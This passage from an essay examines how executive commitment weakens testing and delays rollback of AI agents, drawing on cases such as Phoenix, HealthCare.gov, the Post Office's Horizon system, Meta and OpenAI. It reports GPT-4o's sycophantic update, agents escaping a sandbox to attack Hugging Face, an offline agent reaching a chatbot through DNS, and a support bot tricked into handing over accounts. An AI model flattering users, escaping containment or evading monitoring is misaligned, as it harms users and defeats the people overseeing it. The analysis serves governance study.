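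The department paid for an outside review of whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives had authority over the reviewers. The executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, which included only project staff. The review concluded that Phoenix was ready, although its findings raised serious concerns about security and contingency plans.

A second review was more independent. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees government spending, hired the consultancy Gartner after other departments raised concerns. Gartner warned on 11 February 2016 that incomplete testing and unfixed defects might prevent Phoenix from paying people accurately. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider the report before the launch.

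Fourteen departments and agencies had also reported significant concerns, some about failed and unfinished tests. The project's representatives assured senior officials that the department had resolved these problems or had ways around them. On 18 February the executives told their Deputy Minister, the department's top official, that everything was ready, but did not mention the serious problems they knew about. The first wave went live six days later. By June 2017 Phoenix had overpaid or underpaid employees by a total of more than C$520 million.

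The auditors concluded that the executives put schedule and budget ahead of functionality and security, which is good evidence that commitment to a plan weakened the testing. Staffing plans added to the pressure. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 pay-advisor positions with 550 jobs at a new centre. The project's representatives warned that a delay would leave too few pay advisors and too little money to keep the old system running.

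There is less evidence that the executives were defending their earlier judgement. The auditors questioned whether the executives fully understood the system's problems, so they may have ignored warnings because they didn't see how important they were. A budget gap of C$119 million would also have tempted managers to cut tests even if they had no attachment to Phoenix.

The auditors also blamed a lack of oversight. The Deputy Minister received information about the project only from the executives, and internal auditors never examined Phoenix even though departmental files showed plans for four audits. With better oversight, the Deputy Minister could have learned that the system had failed its tests, even if the executives had remained just as committed.

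### HealthCare.gov

In Canada the executives mainly protected a budget and a timetable. The launch of HealthCare.gov, the US health-insurance website, also involved a public promise from the White House. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2016), which investigates the US health department, interviewed 86 people about the project and reviewed thousands of documents.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency building the site, received 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. A technical adviser wrote six reports in 2012, and an outside firm wrote 11 over two years. The health secretary also hired McKinsey to review the project in early 2013. But the outside firm's reports went only to technical staff, and McKinsey's recommendations went only to senior officials. The agency's deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, said technical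 staff had not known about McKinsey's findings.

Leaders did not necessarily become more alarmed as bad news increased, because negative reports were so common that they no longer alerted people, and officials were used to large projects having problems. Many staff also stopped telling leaders about new faults. Their emails suggest that they expected to succeed in the end and were too busy to answer executives' questions. Fear of a powerful sponsor was at most part of the reason for their silence.

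In July 2013, a week after its planned launch, an early part of the site that let people create accounts turned out to have 105 defects. The agency then began cutting features and adding staff. By August, staff and contractors knew they could not finish testing before the launch on 1 October. They never completed an end-to-end test, which checks whether all the parts work together, because the parts arrived too late. The technical team prioritized launching on time over testing, and one official described the launch itself as a test.

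Security testing was also incomplete. Before a federal system can operate, a senior official must accept its risks by signing an authorisation, which at CMS usually lasts one to three years. A week before the launch, the agency's security chief warned that the main part of the site did not reasonably meet its security requirements. The head of the agency then signed a six-month authorisation, on condition that staff complete the tests and monitor the system.

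This lowered the standard for launch after a bad result, but unlike with Phoenix, a named official accepted the risk in writing and set a deadline for the missing work. If the retailer's chief executive signed a similar exception for the refund agent, customers would still be exposed, but nobody could later claim that the agent had passed.

Users overwhelmed the site within two hours of its opening, and only six people managed to choose an insurance plan on the first day.

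The clearest link to executive commitment comes from CGI Federal, the main contractor. It told investigators that it hadn't asked for a delay because it believed CMS would refuse, given the White House's public commitment to 1 October. The contractor kept quiet without being ordered to, so leaders lost a chance to reconsider the date. However, this is the contractor's own explanation, and it is more flattering than admitting that it had misjudged its progress.

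Staff had other reasons not to delay. Some wrongly believed the law required the website to open on 1 October, when it only required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January. Others feared a delay would help members of Congress who wanted to repeal the health reform.

The inspector general's most critical finding was that the HealthCare.gov project lacked a clear leader, which slowed decisions and left nobody with a full view of the problems. Late policy changes and poor contract management also reduced the time for testing. These findings suggest that the failure was not simply a case of a powerful sponsor overruling the testers. The project had strong political backing, but nobody had both the authority and the information to use the test results in setting the launch date. A sponsor closely involved in the work might have helped.

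The following year, CMS put quality ahead of speed, tested extensively and postponed features that weren't ready. The White House presumably still wanted the site to succeed, so its support did not make weak testing inevitable. By then, though, everyone involved had already seen a launch fail.

Governments investigate projects like Phoenix and HealthCare.gov because they failed. Other projects launch on a promised date with unfinished tests and work well enough that no one investigates. The inquiries are therefore good evidence of how commitment can weaken testing, but they can't show how often it does.

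### When users like a faulty model

The best-documented AI case concerns ChatGPT, a chatbot rather than an agent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

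OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". A small share of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

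The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They raised concerns about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process did not test for. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

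Users' approval may also have helped cause the fault. Developers train a model by rewarding some answers more than others, and for this update OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It then relied partly on users' reactions to judge the result. If people tend to reward flattery, both training and testing will favour a flattering model, so a high test score does not independently confirm that training went well.

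The refund agent could have the same problem. If the retailer trained it to please customers and then judged it by customer satisfaction, it might learn to accept weak proof of identity. That would raise its score, because honest customers dislike extra questions, but it would also make fraud easier.

OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers who talk to every new version probably often notice something odd, and most oddities are harmless. Suppose they felt uneasy about every seriously faulty update but also about 30% of sound ones, and that one update in 20 was seriously faulty. Among 100 updates, they would flag all five faulty ones and about 28 of the 95 sound ones, so only 15% of the flagged updates would be seriously faulty. That could still justify a week of further investigation, but blocking every update that felt wrong would hold back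 many sound ones.

OpenAI has not described any executive pressure to launch the update, and the company withdrew it within days. The case is good evidence that favourable user metrics can outweigh testers' judgement, but it doesn't show that a leader's commitment was the reason. A team without an executive sponsor might also have trusted the metrics. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was hard to quantify.

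### The resignation of David Robinson

More than a year later, OpenAI employee David Robinson said that the company's launches still left too little room for care. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic.

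Robinson objected to OpenAI's method as well as its pace. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he criticized "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his concern that the stakes of inevitable failures were growing as AI became more capable, and he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to copy the approach of nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup prevent one human mistake from causing a disaster.

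David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He said more bluntly in a radio interview that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

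OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's account deserves weight because few people saw more of how OpenAI turned test results into public safety claims. It also fits the earlier report that OpenAI executives put a release date ahead of two employees' warnings. But Robinson describes a culture of haste, which is a broader charge than an executive sponsor weakening a particular test. Competition could cause the same haste, and an employee who resigns in protest is more likely to be critical than one who stays.

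However, Constantin reported that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that OpenAI's leaders don't always overrule its testers, but not that the tests were thorough, because a weak test can still catch a serious fault.

Another dispute concerned who runs the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Even if the report was accurate, the effect on testing would depend on who the testers reported to and whether they could still block a launch.

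### Asking staff what a model can do

When a model does well on every available test, a company may have to rely on the opinions of its own staff. Anthropic did so in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public report on the model's abilities and safety. It needed to judge whether the model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which would trigger stricter safeguards. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

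Employees who use a model every day know things about it that outsiders don't, such as whether it recovers from mistakes or loses track of a long project. A short test may miss these things. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, the result would be consistent with up to about 17% of its staff thinking the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

The employees also have a reason to answer "no", since a "yes" could delay a product their company wants to sell. But staff who are proud of a model may exaggerate what it can do, which would make them more likely to say it had crossed the threshold. It is unclear from the survey's result which bias was stronger, or whether either affected the answers.

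At the retailer, the direction of the pressure would be easier to predict. If the sponsor asked the team that runs the refund agent whether it was safe, pride in the agent and fear of delay would both push the team towards "yes". Surveys about whether a system is safe are therefore riskier than surveys about whether it is powerful. A company that uses either kind could reduce the pressure by letting people answer anonymously and publishing the exact question.

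### Whether AI reviewers would be less biased

A company could instead ask a language model to read the test results. A model has no bonus or promotion to lose, and the company can give it the results without saying who bought the agent. But models learn from human writing and might have learned to defend earlier decisions as people do.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested this in 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. The first 2,000 trials used Staw's task. In half of them the model made the first choice itself, and in the other half it took over from a predecessor. The table compares its average allocations with those of Staw's students, in millions of dollars out of $20 million.

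| Average given to the division that got the first money | Students, 1976 | o4-mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 13.07 | 4.65 |
| Own choice, good results | 9.18 | 14.41 |
| Someone else's choice, bad results | 9.43 | 5.18 |
| Someone else's choice, good results | 8.35 | 14.19 |

The model moved most of the money away from failing divisions and was slightly harsher on those it had chosen itself, which is the opposite of self-justification. But Staw's experiment is famous, so the model may have recognised the case and given the answer experts approve of. It also had no real stake in its first choice, even though the researchers told it that its job depended on sound judgement.

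In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a fictional vice president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it never supported the vice president's plan to put more money into the same division. This may suggest that an AI reviewer could stand up to a sponsor, but the model's advice may not be a reliable guide to how it would review a real project. It reportedly also rejected 94% of plans to reinvest after good results and supported 86% of plans to move money away from a successful division. Those figures are hard to reconcile with its support for successful divisions in the first experiment.

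Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model discuss what to do about a failing investment, in 500 trials. The copies escalated their commitment 46% of the time when one had the final say and the other advised it, and 99% of the time when they were equals. If that result holds, a panel of AI reviewers could be worse than a single one, because the reviewers might talk each other into agreement.

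At least one of the paper's reported figures must be wrong, though. The average share of money that went to the consumer division is given as 46% in one group and 99% in the other, identical to the escalation rates. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the paper gives 49%. It would be unwise to choose between one reviewer and several based on this experiment.

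In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive under heavy personal pressure. The executive had championed a now-failing division for over two decades, owned stock options tied to it, feared losing their job, was getting divorced and had to pay for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and in 97% of these trials it gave at least 60%.

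This experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how much the model would have given the division without the personal story. The model may also just have been predicting what a person in its assigned role would do. And the executive in the story would gain financially from a recovery, so career and financial incentives could explain the result just as well as self-justification could.

Still, the contrast between the first and last experiments matters for companies that use AI reviewers, because they write the reviewers' instructions. If the retailer asked a model to "help our team show that the refund agent is ready", the model might adopt the sponsor's point of view, and a model as sycophantic as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o would be even more likely to. The reviewer would probably judge more fairly if the retailer gave it the test plan, the original pass mark and the results without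 mentioning who wanted which answer.

The results come from one model released in April 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced it. Newer models may resist this kind of pressure better, or they may be better at playing a loyal executive. Even an unbiased model could review only the evidence it received. If Phoenix's executives had given an AI reviewer the same questions and the same list of project staff to interview, it would probably not have heard from the departments that knew the system wasn't ready.

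## Whether executive backing delays rollback

To tell whether executive backing delayed a rollback, an investigator first needs to know how quickly the company could have withdrawn the agent. Suppose support staff have reported stolen accounts, a refund agent has failed its tests, and its executive sponsor has read both the reports and the test results but left the agent's permissions in place. The sponsor may be too attached to the agent, but withdrawing it may also have become slow or very expensive.

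### What withdrawing an agent requires

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it still had the previous version. For the retailer, rolling back means restoring a department of 400 people, which is much harder.

Rollback is difficult partly because the company must also undo what the agent has already done. If engineers kept a log of old email addresses, they can return a stolen account to its owner in minutes, but they can't recover a refund that a thief has spent. Withdrawing the agent still prevents new thefts, so a company has more reason to withdraw an agent early if its actions can't be reversed.

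Rollback also requires the earlier process to still work. The retailer may have cancelled its licences for the software that human staff used, or changed its refund policy without updating the staff's instructions. Running the old process alongside the agent for a few months avoids this problem but reduces the savings that justified buying the agent.

The old process also needs people who know how to run it. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. In a team of three, each engineer would be on call every third week, or every second week if a colleague were ill or on holiday. Gergely also describes teams at Meta that lost critical knowledge when the company moved their key engineers to other work. New recruits can join the rota long before they learn what those engineers knew.

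Someone on call needs the authority to stop the agent without the executive sponsor's approval. If an engineer has to get that approval at 3 a.m., the agent keeps running until the sponsor responds.

A company might take months to withdraw an agent that nobody wants to keep if it has scrapped the old software, dismissed too many people or given no one the authority to stop the agent. Executive backing can still cause the delay indirectly, because the sponsor often makes these decisions.

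### When withdrawal pays

Suppose a retailer's agent saves $200,000 a month compared with human staff, and a serious incident, such as a mass theft of accounts, costs the company $3 million. If the chance of a serious incident in any month is *p*, the expected monthly loss is *p* × $3 million. The company should keep the agent if that loss is less than $200,000, which is true when *p* is below about 6.7%.

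At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $150,000, so the company gains $50,000 a month on average by keeping the agent. At 8%, the expected loss is $240,000, and the company loses $40,000 a month.

If three in eight serious incidents go unreported, a true chance of 8% looks like 5% (8% × 5/8). A sponsor who applies the rule correctly to the incident reports would then keep an agent that the company should withdraw. Few companies would overlook a $3 million loss, but staff might record its cause as user error, which would also keep it off the agent's record.

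Waiting for more evidence may not help much. An agent with a 5% monthly chance of a serious incident has a 54% chance of having none in a year, and an agent with an 8% monthly chance has a 37% chance. A year without a serious incident is therefore only weak evidence that the agent's risk is acceptable, and two reasonable executives could disagree about that for a long time.

The rule also counts only the company's losses. If each incident costs customers another $2 million that the retailer never repays, the total cost is $5 million and the break-even chance falls to 4%. An agent with a 5% chance would then be profitable for the retailer but do more harm than good overall.

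### How job cuts raise the cost of withdrawal

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of withdrawal. Suppose the retailer has dismissed its support staff, and withdrawal would cost it $1.5 million in recruitment, training and orders lost while customers wait. The retailer expects a much safer model in a year, so the cost spread over those 12 months is $125,000 a month. Withdrawal then pays only if the expected loss from incidents is more than $325,000 a month. The table shows how this threshold rises with the cost of withdrawal.

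| One-off cost of withdrawal | Monthly chance of a serious incident above which withdrawal pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| $300,000 | 7.5% |
| $600,000 | 8.3% |
| $1.5 million | 10.8% |

If the chance is 10%, keeping the agent for the year loses $1.2 million on average and withdrawing it costs $1.5 million, so an executive who keeps it is making the better decision for the company.

Dismissing the staff so early may still have been a mistake. Suppose that before the cuts, leaders thought the agent was equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of a serious incident each month. They could have kept the staff for three months to check the agent's actions, which would have saved no money but shown which figure was right. A 1% agent would then have earned $170,000 a month for a year, or $2.04 million, and the company would have dropped a 10% agent at no further cost. The expected value of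 waiting is

0.5 × $2,040,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $1,020,000.

If the company cuts the jobs at once, it gains an average of $105,000 over the first three months. Over the following year it either gains $2.04 million or loses $1.2 million, since by then it is cheaper to keep even the bad agent. The expected value is

$105,000 + 0.5 × $2,040,000 − 0.5 × $1,200,000 = $525,000.

Cutting jobs early costs the company nearly half a million dollars on average, even if it makes every later decision correctly. A delayed rollback after large job cuts is therefore poor evidence that the executive was biased. The timing of the cuts, and what leaders knew about the agent when they made them, would be more informative.

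A sponsor could also exaggerate this argument for delay by being too optimistic about when the safer model will arrive. If it took two years instead of one, the threshold would fall from 10.8% to 8.8%, and the company should withdraw an agent with a 10% chance of a serious incident. Full withdrawal is also rarely the only alternative. Suppose that removing the agent's power to change email addresses cut its savings to $150,000 a month but reduced the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 1%. The retailer would go from losing $100,000 a month to gaining $120,000. If it had to spend $300,000 on a small team to handle those changes, the $220,000 monthly improvement would cover that in less than two months.

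### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office defended Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, for many years after it had evidence of the system's faults. It began introducing Horizon in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed false shortfalls, the Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

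Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences.

Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people, as quoted in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025).

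The Post Office had several opportunities to change course. In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants it had hired, reported defects in Horizon that had affected 76 branches. Second Sight also said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, which the Post Office could quote in its favour. That same month, one of the Post Office's own lawyers advised that a Fujitsu engineer whose expert evidence had supported prosecutions had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office still defended Horizon against a group of subpostmasters in the High Court, and lost in December 2019.

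The original sponsor's desire to justify the decision can't explain all of this, because the Post Office changed chief executives several times and the later ones had not chosen Horizon. Each conviction made it more expensive and embarrassing to admit that the evidence was unreliable, so even a new leader with no attachment to the system would have had a strong reason to defend it. Similarly, each dismissal makes it more expensive to withdraw an AI agent.

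The delay did not save the Post Office money in the end. In *We apologise unreservedly*, Railton puts the compensation at over £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people. But for most of the period the subpostmasters bore the cost, so the people deciding whether to continue had little reason to consider it.

The Post Office could also have acted without replacing Horizon, which it was still using in 2025. It needed some system to run its branches, but it could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft, ended the prosecutions and investigated shortfalls properly. Those changes would have prevented much of the harm. A retailer can likewise remove an agent's most dangerous permissions and keep the rest.

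The inquiry's report has yet to address how far particular leaders caused the delay. The first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said on 8 July 2026 that the other five volumes were still "some months away" and would appear together, following events in order from Horizon's beginnings. In an apology published by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, said that many people had made harmful choices "over two decades" and that the company had not listened to subpostmasters. His account points to a failure of the whole institution more than to one committed sponsor.

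### Meta's Project OT

In 2026 Meta planned to cut much more of its workforce than it eventually did. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior colleagues drew up the plan in January at his compound in Hawaii, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters. Under Project OT (Organisation Transformation), AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would supervise it.

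Executives explored scenarios that would have cut many teams by as much as 60%. Some employees would move to new units and others would lose their jobs. One human-resources executive projected that the job losses would equal or exceed the roughly 25% cuts Meta had made three years earlier. The restructuring would happen in two waves, in May and November.

Warnings about the agents came before the first wave. TechSpot reported that infrastructure teams raised concerns in March about the growing amount of AI-generated code, and that one internal post mentioned "reliability warning signs". An April post said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

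On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg cancelled planning for the November wave of layoffs. The next day Meta went ahead with the first wave, cutting about 8,000 jobs, or roughly 10% of its staff. It also moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Reuters obtained internal posts that show the following changes from a year earlier.

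| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | 40% |
| Time staff spent responding to incidents | 70% |

Code changes at Meta rose to 3.2 times their earlier level, while user-facing features rose to 1.36 times, so the number of features per code change fell by more than half. This suggests that the agents increased the amount of code much more than the number of improvements users would notice. The comparison is rough, because a lot of useful infrastructure work never becomes a feature. Meta declined to comment on the figures.

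The rise in incidents is harder to interpret. There were 56% fewer major incidents per code change than a year earlier, but about 3% more per new feature. If agents split the same work into many small changes, incidents per change would fall even if Meta's systems were no safer. The time spent on each incident rose by about 21%, which could mean the incidents were worse or fewer experienced engineers were available. Transfers and layoffs had cut some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May.

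Meta confirmed the project, the two waves and the 60% figure, but disputed the impression they gave. It described Project OT as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data. The most drastic scenarios covered only certain teams and excluded several major units, and the company said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. Meta also said the scenarios had always included moving people to other jobs instead of dismissing them, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Executives had not yet settled on a number of job losses for the second wave when Zuckerberg dropped it, The Next Web reported.

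Cancelling the wave reversed a staffing plan but did not roll back any deployment of agents. By June at least 11 units had reorganised into small teams as planned, and Meta still intended to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure during the year. But the cancellation did make it easier to withdraw agents later, because employees who stay can take work back from them. Meta also let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

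Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By May employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that the agents were falling short, and some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. These pressures would not all lead to the same decision. Investors might have wanted Meta to spend less on chips, which it didn't do, and might have welcomed further job cuts. The agents' disappointing performance was a good reason to keep more people, but also to slow the move to small teams, which Meta continued.

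The employee revolt is the explanation that best fits the decision, because the cancelled layoffs were what employees feared most. After the first wave, Zuckerberg also told staff that they needed more stability and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. But leaders who had lost confidence in the agents might have given the same reassurance. The 220% and 36% figures come from a June post, so they could have prompted the May decision only if leaders had already seen similar numbers.

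None of this shows how Meta responded to warnings about particular agents. In June hackers used its AI customer-support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account. According to Gergely, anyone could take over an account by asking the bot to replace the email address. The hypothetical refund agent has almost exactly the same fault. But the reported warnings in March and April concerned code and internal systems, so the hack doesn't show that leaders had ignored a warning about the bot.

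In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not "accelerated" as he expected over at least the previous four months. He still expected benefits within three to six months, or by January 2027 at the latest. If they haven't appeared by then, a decision to wait another six months would be better evidence of escalation than anything that happened in May.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are among the strongest evidence that leaders committed to AI agents will sometimes roll them back. On 20 July it discovered that agents had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and were attacking Hugging Face. It shut them down and restricted its most advanced models' ability to run code in its research systems. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release.

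OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also slowed down because of early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

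OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when an agent without internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The agent used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company halted all use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

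Competition gave OpenAI a reason to continue. Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public. A pause could leave OpenAI's next model behind Anthropic's. However, Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outran its safety work, so a public promise can commit a leader to stopping as well as to continuing.

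Pausing training is easier than withdrawing an agent that customers use, though. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on the paused training runs, so the company didn't need to replace them with an earlier process or extra staff. ChatGPT stayed in service and kept earning money during the pause.

The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. OpenAI acted quickly after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, but two employees had emailed executives warnings about poor monitoring months earlier, according to The New York Times. The case contradicts the claim that executive backing delays action if the count starts at the attack, but fits it if the count starts at the emails. Haste and competition could also explain why the executives did nothing after the emails.

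Some delays have technical causes. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's rules, published in August, gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause a run. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

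### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies publicly reversed plans to replace customer-service staff with AI. One was the Swedish payments company Klarna, which announced in February 2024 that after a month in service its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

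Siemiatkowski, who had championed the assistant in public, is a clear example of a sponsor who changed course without being replaced. But he changed only part of the plan, since Klarna kept the assistant for most enquiries. He could present the new recruits as an improvement to the service, which is less embarrassing than admitting that the assistant had failed. The change also took more than a year, and it is not publicly known when Klarna's managers first noticed the fall in quality.

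Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised, admitting that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

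The reversal cost the bank little because it involved only 45 jobs and came within weeks, before the bank had to replace everyone it planned to dismiss. Customers were also still calling, and their unanswered calls gave the union evidence that managers couldn't easily explain away. Like Meta, the bank reversed a staffing decision. It did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

### What made reversal possible

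Several of these reversals followed outside pressure. The Post Office lost in court, Commonwealth Bank faced a tribunal, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which made the problem hard to keep private. Klarna's decision looks more like its leader's own choice, although unhappy customers may have forced it. Visible problems did the most to bring about a reversal when they appeared quickly, as they did at Commonwealth Bank. Horizon's problems were spread across hundreds of branches, and the Post Office could treat each one as individual dishonesty.

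Zuckerberg, Siemiatkowski and Altman all reversed decisions without losing their jobs, which counts against the strong claim that companies must replace a sponsor before they can stop. Their examples may not apply to less powerful sponsors. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so investors can't dismiss him for changing his mind. In Fox and Staw's experiment, people with insecure jobs were the ones who stuck with a failing policy, and the product executive who bought the refund agent is probably closer to their position than to Zuckerberg's.

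The public cases are a biased sample. A company that removes a permission from an agent has no reason to announce it, so prompt rollbacks are probably more common than they appear in the news. Long delays also stay hidden if nobody outside the company discovers the harm.

A company with good records could measure the effect. For each system that caused harm, it could count the days between the first written warning and the first cut in the system's permissions. It could compare systems that had a senior sponsor with those that didn't, matching them by the severity of the warning and the cost of withdrawal. If the sponsored systems kept their permissions longer, executive backing would be a likely cause. If the sponsor's job cuts made withdrawal expensive, the company should count the resulting delay as part of the sponsor's effect, even if the cuts came months before the first warning.

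## Taking the decision away from the sponsor

Zuckerberg, Siemiatkowski and Altman changed course themselves, but a company can't rely on every sponsor to do that. It can give the decision about a faulty agent to someone else, or decide before any results come in what conditions would lead it to withdraw the agent. Researchers have tested both remedies in experiments and studied what happens in banks when a decision is handed to someone else. Both remedies seem to help somewhat, but a handover can also give people a reason to hide the bad news that would trigger it.

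### Fixing the terms in advance

In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways to reduce commitment to a losing choice. One was to set a minimum target in advance and change policy if the project missed it. Another was to make failure less threatening to the decision-maker. A third was process accountability, which means judging people on how they reach a decision instead of how it turns out. They reported that all three reduced commitment.

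The accountability result has not replicated. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated that part of the study in 2021, keeping the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible, and found no effect. They also found none in a second attempt with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. They did not retest minimum targets or reduced threat. The retailer could still judge its sponsor on the quality of decisions, which seems fairer than judging on luck, but it shouldn't expect this to make the sponsor quicker to withdraw the refund agent.

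William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested five decision aids on senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997). The executives had to decide whether to stop a new product that was failing after its launch, and they showed a strong bias towards continuing. Neither better information nor asking executives to commit at launch to their own stopping rule did much to reduce the bias. The aids that worked best were committing executives to a rule already set for them and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop. The new decision-maker did slightly better than the rule, but neither removed the bias.

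This is more relevant to AI agents than most escalation research because the participants were senior executives. It also casts doubt on the common practice of having an agent's sponsor write its success criteria. A sponsor might choose a limit that the agent is almost certain to meet, or might feel free to revise a limit they set themselves. The retailer would do better to have someone else set the limit.

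*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) is consistent with the weak effect of better information. In that study, people responsible for a failing decision searched for information fairly evenly but judged what they found in favour of their earlier choice. A clearer dashboard of stolen accounts would therefore help a sponsor who hadn't seen the figures more than one who had seen them and explained them away.

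### Reassuring or blaming the sponsor

In 1987, Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to have different people make the first decision and later ones. They also advised telling competent managers of failing projects that their original decision had been reasonable, so that they would feel less need to rescue the project.

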